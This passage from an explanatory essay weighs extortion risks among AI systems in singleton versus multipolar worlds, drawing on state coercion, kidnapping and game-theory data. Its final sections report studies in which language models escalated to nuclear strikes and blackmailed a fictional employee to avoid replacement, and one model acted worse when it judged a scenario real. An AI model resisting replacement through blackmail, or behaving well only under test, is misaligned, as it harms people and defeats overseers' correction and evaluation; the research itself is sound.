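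Tomasik makes a similar point about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would still need science, factories and workers, so it might experiment on sentient creatures or build machines that suffer. He thinks some systems of this kind would cause much more suffering than one with humane values, while others would cause less. He also estimated a 70% chance, roughly, that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would increase total suffering, leaving aside possible compromises between people with different values. The figure is a personal judgement, but it shows why someone worried about suffering might not trust even a singleton under human control.

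A world with many powerful AI systems could contain some that are as indifferent to suffering as a single dominant AI might be. Suppose, with invented figures, that each system has a 50% chance of being indifferent, and that an indifferent system uses 4% of its resources in ways that cause suffering. If one system controls everything, the share of all resources used this way is either 0% or 4%, with an average of 2%. If 100 systems have equal resources and acquire their values independently, the average is still 2%, but a share close to 0% or 4% is much less likely.

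The multipolar world also allows both trade and threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's essay that a minority that cares about digital beings could pay everyone else to improve their lives, if doing so is cheap enough. Suppose executed threats add one percentage point to the share of resources that cause suffering. If trade eliminates three quarters of the original 2%, the total is 1.5%, which is better than the average under a singleton. If trade eliminates only a quarter, the total is 2.5%, which is worse. On these assumptions, the multipolar world does better than the singleton average only if trade prevents more suffering than threats cause.

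Someone who thinks that happiness can outweigh suffering may compare the two worlds differently. Sotala and Gloor discuss Carl Shulman's argument about civilisations that devote some resources to producing as much pleasure or suffering as possible. If the two are equally easy to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure could leave more happiness than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor conclude that suffering may be unlikely to exceed happiness unless a singleton without compassion prevents anyone from producing the pleasure. They add that civilisations might deliberately create suffering to extort agents that want to reduce it, which makes astronomical suffering more likely even if happiness outweighs it.

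### Concentrated power and lasting mistakes

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the correct moral view. Some readers of their drafts thought that, under good conditions, even a global dictator would discover what is valuable and pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill disagree because they doubt that moral reflection leads everyone to the same values.

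They also worry that some earlier, irreversible choice may prevent the people who make the most important decisions from bringing about a very good future. A singleton makes this more dangerous because nobody outside it could reverse the mistake or show by example that another policy worked better.

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft comparing worlds with one and with several superintelligent systems, gives an argument that people could survive in a multipolar world even if most of the systems did not share human values. Enough aligned systems might protect them, or people might gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. But people could also become what the draft calls a "civilian casualty" of conflict between the systems.

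### Limits to a singleton's reach

The transition to a single dominant AI could cause the kind of conflict that such an AI is supposed to prevent. Rivals that expect one system to become dominant have reason to fight or threaten it while they still can, like the declining system in the earlier example. The leading system may also have less reason to keep its promises, since a reputation for honesty is of little use to it if it expects to have no rivals left.

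Extortion could continue after one power became dominant. A singleton, as Bostrom defines it, can contain many agents with their own goals. If it let factions control resources, they could threaten one another unless its central agency stopped them. That agency would be strong enough to punish any faction, but it would still have to detect threats and decide what counted as one.

A singleton on Earth might still have extraterrestrial rivals. Tomasik reports Oesterheld's suggestion that competition with them could push the singleton to build more powerful successors before it could verify that they shared its goals. Its values could then drift, even if they were humane at first. A distant civilisation could also try to extort it, so a singleton would prevent extortion only within the region it controlled.

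Neither Sotala and Gloor nor Tomasik concludes that a world with a single dominant AI would be better or worse overall than one with rival AIs. Sotala and Gloor describe suffering that a singleton could prevent and suffering that it could cause, but don't estimate which is greater. Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering, which is a different comparison because either kind of AI could exist alone or alongside rivals.

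### Numbers, values and enforcement

Comparisons of singleton and multipolar worlds often change three factors at once: the number of agents, how much their values differ, and whether anyone can enforce rules. The table separates these factors.

| Number of agents | Difference of values | Enforcement | Incentive for extortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | None | Unnecessary | None |
| Several | Very small | Weak | Little, because harming the target's values would harm the threatener's own |
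| Several | Large | Reliable, even against the strongest | Little, unless the enforcer itself extorts |
| Several | Large | Weak | Strong if commitment is cheap and targets have something to concede |

Two agents' values can differ in the relevant sense even if both want the same kind of thing for themselves. Alice and Bob both value money, but Alice doesn't care about Bob's money, so she can threaten to destroy it.

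Extortion requires at least two agents, but adding more does not always make it more likely. A new agent could be another threatener, another target or an ally that helps to punish threats. The argument that extortion is likely depends much more on systems having very different values while enforcement is weak. If systems cared enough about what their rivals valued, or if someone reliably punished threats, most of the incentive to extort would disappear, however many systems there were.

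A singleton is therefore better than a multipolar world at preventing extortion mainly because its enforcement is more reliable. A multipolar world with equally reliable enforcement would be about as safe from extortion, and its members could still trade. But coalitions struggle to provide that enforcement when one system is much stronger than the rest. Suppose the strongest of ten systems has 40% of all power and the other nine split the rest equally. Together the nine can outmatch it, but if three stay out, the other six can only equal it. If the strongest system had more than half of all power, no coalition could outmatch it, and only its own values or earlier commitments would restrain it.

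## Evidence from human coercion and from language models

How well deterrence or a refusal policy would work depends on how often targets yield, how often threateners follow through, and whether refusals discourage further threats. There is no record of powerful AI systems extorting one another, so the evidence comes from states, kidnappers, laboratory games and language models in simulated disputes.

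### How often states yield

In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), the political scientist Todd Sechser collected 210 cases in which one or more states demanded that another state change something and threatened military force if it refused. Political scientists call such threats compellent, as opposed to deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are. Sechser included only cases with an explicit demand for a material change. He left out threats between states already at war, threats against rebels and other non-state groups, and cases where a state had already seized what it wanted.

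The targets complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4%. Sechser counts partial compliance as a failure. If Alice's threats succeeded this often and she carried out every one that failed, she would gain about $121 per threat:

0.414 · $1,000 − 0.586 · $500 ≈ $121.

A state might do much worse at the same success rate, because a war can cost far more than half of what it demanded.

Threats worked better when the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres. With such a show of force, 81 of 162 threats succeeded (50%), compared with 6 of 48 (12.5%) without one. This fits the idea that costly signals are more convincing than words. But mobilisation also puts forces where they can fight, so targets may have yielded because their military position had worsened. Challengers that mobilised may also have cared more about the dispute from the start.

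Sechser found no sign that democracies make more convincing threats than other states. Democracies' threats succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 42.1% for other states. Some theories predict that democracies would be more convincing because their leaders suffer politically if they back down in public.

### Why the success rate can mislead

These figures cover only the threats that states chose to make. Suppose again that 60 of Alice's 100 targets would yield and 40 would refuse. If she threatens everyone, her success rate is 60%. If she can identify 20 of the refusers and leaves them alone, it rises to 75%, although nobody has become more willing to yield. Selection can also lower the rate. If 30 of the 60 are so obviously vulnerable that they yield before she threatens them, she threatens only the other 70 and succeeds with 30 of them, or 43%.

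Threateners tend to avoid targets that they expect to refuse, and the most vulnerable targets may never receive an explicit threat, so a success rate of 41.4% doesn't measure how often a randomly chosen state would yield. If AI systems could predict one another better than states can, they might succeed more often simply because they would make fewer hopeless threats.

Selection may also help explain why stronger states did worse. Challengers succeeded in 36.2% of cases when they spent more on their armed forces than their targets did, and in 59.6% when they did not. Nuclear-armed states threatening states without nuclear weapons succeeded in only 6 of 33 cases. A weak state may make a threat only when it has good reason to expect success, whereas a strong state can risk failure or demand more.

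Sechser offers a different explanation. A target has more reason to protect its reputation against a powerful challenger, because a state that yields to a strong neighbour may expect further demands. Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, tested this idea on more than 200 threats and found that challengers with less ability to make future challenges succeeded more often. Bob reasons similarly when he refuses to pay $1,000 because he expects nine more demands. This suggests that a very powerful AI system might have trouble extorting others unless it could convince them that it would not make further demands.

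### What states do after a refusal

Failed threats do not always lead to force. Iran's revolutionary government rejected American demands to release its hostages and kept them until 1981, by which time the threat of force had faded. But when Iraq rejected an American demand in 1990 to leave Kuwait, the United States and its allies drove Iraqi forces out.

Sechser records for each case whether the challenger used violence, whether at least 100 people on the target's side died, and whether the challenger took by force what it had demanded. The published summary doesn't report how often challengers carried out their threats overall, so the 123 threats that did not bring full compliance can't all be counted as executed.

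Even a complete count would overstate how often states carry out the kind of threat that matters for extortion. A state that invades disputed territory may gain something by it, unlike Alice when she presses her button. Expelling Iraq from Kuwait, for example, achieved what the threat had demanded. If a state would have preferred invading to dropping the matter even without having made a demand, the demand was closer to a warning than to a threat. Some challengers even hope for a refusal, as Austria did in July 1914, when it made harsh demands on Serbia because its leaders wanted a public justification for war.

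Threateners might also follow through to impress others, as Alice did when ten more targets were watching. The University of Virginia reports that Sechser's research gives little support to this motive among states. Following through seemed to do little for a state's reputation and to have considerable drawbacks. A threatener that understood this would have less reason to carry out a failed threat to impress others, but leaders can misjudge how others will react.

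### Ransoms and later kidnappings

Kidnapping offers a better test of refusal policies, because kidnappers can choose new victims after seeing which governments pay. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, divided countries into three groups by how often they made concessions. They modelled kidnappings as a random count whose average rate could change abruptly, and estimated the dates of those changes from the data.

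"Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers" found that kidnappers' successes in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries. For the longer period 1978–2013, the estimate was 26% to 57%. Both results support the idea that giving in to one threat encourages others, but the large difference between them suggests that the size of the effect depends on the period.

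The United States had a policy of making no concessions to kidnappers, but it still had 84 kidnapping victims after 2001, more than any other country. Some kidnappers wanted publicity more than money, and a refusal could bring them publicity. Sandler thought there would have been many more American victims if the government had paid. The estimates are consistent with this, but nobody can observe what would have happened under another policy.

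Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at RAND, was more sceptical. According to the Times of Israel, he said at a 2014 conference that the evidence for deterrence was "meager and unconvincing". He thought destroying the organisations responsible was the most effective way to reduce kidnappings, but he still saw sound reasons to refuse their demands. For example, ransoms can pay for more attacks, and political concessions give hostage takers influence over government policy.

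Several changes often happened at once, so it is hard to tell what caused a decline in hostage-taking. HSToday describes how kidnappings in Latin America fell as governments destroyed the groups behind them, often through brutal repression. Embassy takeovers also became rarer as governments fortified embassies and became less willing to meet demands. These declines strengthened the belief that refusing demands deters hostage-taking, although better defences or the destruction of the groups could also explain them.

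The statistical comparison by Brandt and colleagues is stronger evidence than the timing of these declines, but it can't rule out every other cause. The groups that won concessions may have been the most capable and might have taken more hostages anyway. Most likely, concessions encourage some further kidnappings, and refusal doesn't deter many others. For AI systems, this supports the argument that refusal reduces the incentive to make threats, but not the stronger claim that agents known to refuse will receive no threats.

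### "Extortion" in repeated games

Biologists and game theorists call a strategy "extortion" when it secures an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. William Press and Freeman Dyson introduced such strategies in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). The extorter cooperates just often enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the other player, while keeping most of the benefit. It makes no explicit threat and doesn't have to commit to a punishment that would lower its own payoff.

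Suppose two players play many rounds of a game. In each round, both get 3 points if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. One player, the extorter, cooperates with a probability that depends only on the last round.

| Last round | Extorter's points above 1 | Other player's points above 1 | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change in its rate of cooperation |
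|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 11/13 | −4/26 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | −1 | 4 | 1/2 | −13/26 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7/26 | +7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column compares the extorter's chance of cooperating next with what it has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the change equals the extorter's points above 1, minus three times the other player's points above 1, all divided by 26. The extorter's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever, so over a long game these changes must average zero. If *s*ₓ is the extorter's average score and *s*ᵧ is the other player's, it follows that

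*s*ₓ − 1 = 3(*s*ᵧ − 1).

The extorter therefore always gains three times as much over the mutual-defection score as the other player does. If the other player always cooperates, it gets about 1.91 points per round and the extorter gets 3.73. If it always defects, both get 1. A player who cares only about its own score does best by cooperating, even though it gets less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation.

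But if the other player refuses to cooperate, the extorter loses three times as much as that player does. Press and Dyson recognised that a player who understood the strategy could hold out for better terms. The game would then resemble one in which one side proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with less.

Extorters also do badly against each other. If both use the strategy above, each must gain three times as much above 1 as the other, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both score 1. In a large population made up almost entirely of extorters, a player who always cooperated would score 1.91, more than the extorters would. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2013), found that extortion could help cooperation to evolve in reasonably large populations but was not the stable outcome.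 Extorters persisted in very small populations. They also did well when two separate populations adapted to each other, and the population that changed more slowly had the advantage.

A world with a few powerful AI systems might resemble the small population more than the large one. The advantage of changing slowly also resembles that of commitment. However, these models assume that successful strategies spread by imitation or reproduction, while powerful AI systems might choose theirs by reasoning about one another.

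In *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski had volunteers play 60 rounds against computer programs. Some programs were extortionate, while others were generous and accepted a smaller share of the gains. The extortionate programs outscored their human opponents, but the generous programs earned more on average because people cooperated with them more. People withheld cooperation from the extortionate programs even though this reduced their own earnings.

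*Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016), by Zhijian Wang and colleagues, reported the opposite result in a much longer game. The volunteers knew they were playing against a computer. After they learned how it behaved, they cooperated about as often with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. People may resist an unfair partner partly because they hope to change its behaviour or resent its intentions. They have less reason to do either if they think the partner is a machine whose behaviour they can't change. An AI system with a visibly rigid bargaining rule might therefore get concessions that a person could not, as in the problem of threateners that resemble boulders.

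### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

Language models let researchers observe both sides of a dispute between AI systems. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then declared what it intended to do and separately chose its actual move from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

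The models made 285 conditional threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". In 77 cases (27%), the opponent de-escalated on the next turn. De-escalation is a much looser measure of success than full compliance with a demand. Opponents might also have de-escalated without a threat, so judging the threats' effect requires comparing the 27% with the de-escalation rate on turns without threats. Many of the threats were meant to deter an attack, which makes them different from extortion.

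No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest option any model chose was returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. When the models de-escalated, they reduced the level of violence without giving up anything the other side had demanded.

GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats but often failed to back them with comparable action, and its opponents learned to discount them. Claude made only 34, and its actions matched them more closely. Yet opponents de-escalated after 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's. Claude made too few threats for this difference to mean much, but the figures don't clearly show that following through more reliably brought quicker concessions.

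Payne also measured how closely each model's actions matched the intentions it had declared, whether or not those intentions included a threat.

| Model | Action matched the declared intention | Went further than declared | Stopped short of what it declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

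Claude usually did what it had declared when little was at stake, but often went further once the crisis reached the nuclear level. Opponents did not adapt to this pattern, although they could see each other's recent behaviour. More capable models might detect it.

Carrying out a nuclear threat rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 18% of tactical nuclear strikes according to the paper's main text, or 14% (4 of 28) according to a table in its appendix.

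GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. The scenarios with deadlines also described different and often more dangerous situations, so the deadline may not have been the only cause. Still, a rival that had seen GPT-5.2 only in the calmer scenarios would have underestimated it, as Claude and Gemini both did.

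Random accidents made some outcomes worse than either side intended. An action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of turning into a more extreme one, and only the side that acted knew it was an accident. Accidents twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once.

### How the rules discouraged yielding

The game's rules make the absence of concessions less surprising. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game. A model that conceded while its opponent attacked therefore lost territory, and the scoring did not reward peace. Threats to launch a full nuclear attack also counted for less until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gave the models a reason to use one.

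The instructions also encouraged aggression. In one scenario, allies would desert a leader who seemed weak, and in another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The models were also given descriptions of the leaders they played, one of whom was "unpredictable" and fond of dramatic gestures. Payne points out that each model kept a recognisable style when it changed sides, so the roles alone don't explain the differences between models. But the roles and rules could still have made all three more aggressive. The results show how these models acted when backing down looked disastrous, but they don't measure how often the models would yield to a demand for money.

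Twenty-one games are also too few for precise comparisons. For example, each model played itself only once, with Claude's game ending on turn 7 and GPT-5.2's lasting all 40 turns. Developers have since released newer versions of all three models, as Payne expected.

Earlier experiments had found aggressive behaviour by language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight fictional countries and found that several tended to escalate conflicts. In another 2024 experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

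Results are more mixed in games with less dramatic instructions. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which the models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative and did poorly against hostile opponents as a result. Systems from different developers may therefore behave differently in a dispute, and a threatener could look for the most accommodating one.

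### Models that blackmailed fictional people

In these games, a model often made threats because its role called for them. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would blackmail someone without being told to. They gave 16 models an ordinary office task at a fictional company. In the main test, the model learned that an employee planned to replace it and came across compromising information about him.

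Many of the models tried to use the information to stop the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Lynch and colleagues deliberately closed off other ways for the models to avoid replacement, so these figures are weak evidence of how often blackmail would occur in normal use. They do show that models from several companies could recognise a chance to gain from a threat and take it without being told to.

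The test ended once a model made a threat, so no real person had to decide whether to give in, and the models did not have to decide what to do after a refusal. The test is therefore evidence that models will make threats, but not that they will carry them out when doing so no longer helps them. The target was also a person, and a rival AI system might be harder to pressure or better at predicting the threat.

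Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test. These statements may not reflect what the model had actually inferred, but the difference suggests that a model might behave well in a test it recognises and worse elsewhere.

Later results from developers are more encouraging but raise the same difficulty. Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that the model almost never behaved this way in such scenarios, but that it often recognised artificial tests as tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, some kinds of harmful behaviour became more common. Training had probably improved the model's behaviour, but the tests could not show by how much.

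### From these cases to advanced AI

A simulated loss has no consequences for a language model outside the game. People and states that carry out threats may lose money, soldiers or power, and these losses can restrain them. A model playing a leader may instead continue the story in whatever way its instructions and its training on human writing make most likely. But an AI agent with real authority might treat a real dispute much as it treated a simulated one. Experiments that vary the prompts and roles but keep the payoffs the same could help separate the effects of the story from those of the incentives.

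The human evidence comes from cases with real stakes, but the agents differ from AI systems. States can't let others inspect how they make decisions, and their leaders can usually abandon a commitment if they accept the embarrassment. AI systems that could open their decision-making to inspection and bind themselves to their commitments might make fewer failed threats than the states in Sechser's data, but carry out a larger share of the threats that fail.

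The finding most likely to carry over to AI systems is that targets consider future demands. States yielded more readily when they expected no further challenges, and concessions to kidnappers seem to have encouraged more kidnappings. Any agent that expected to meet more threateners would face the same incentives. The rates are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on what threateners know, what they lose by following through and which targets they choose.

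Experiments with AI agents could test the central question more directly if both sides could make binding commitments and the target could refuse at the risk of a known harm. Researchers could then count how often threateners commit, how often targets refuse and how often the harm follows. They could also vary how much of the other's reasoning each side can see. The 2026 experiment on surrogate goals tested only how the target responds, and Payne's models could declare their intentions but could not make binding commitments.
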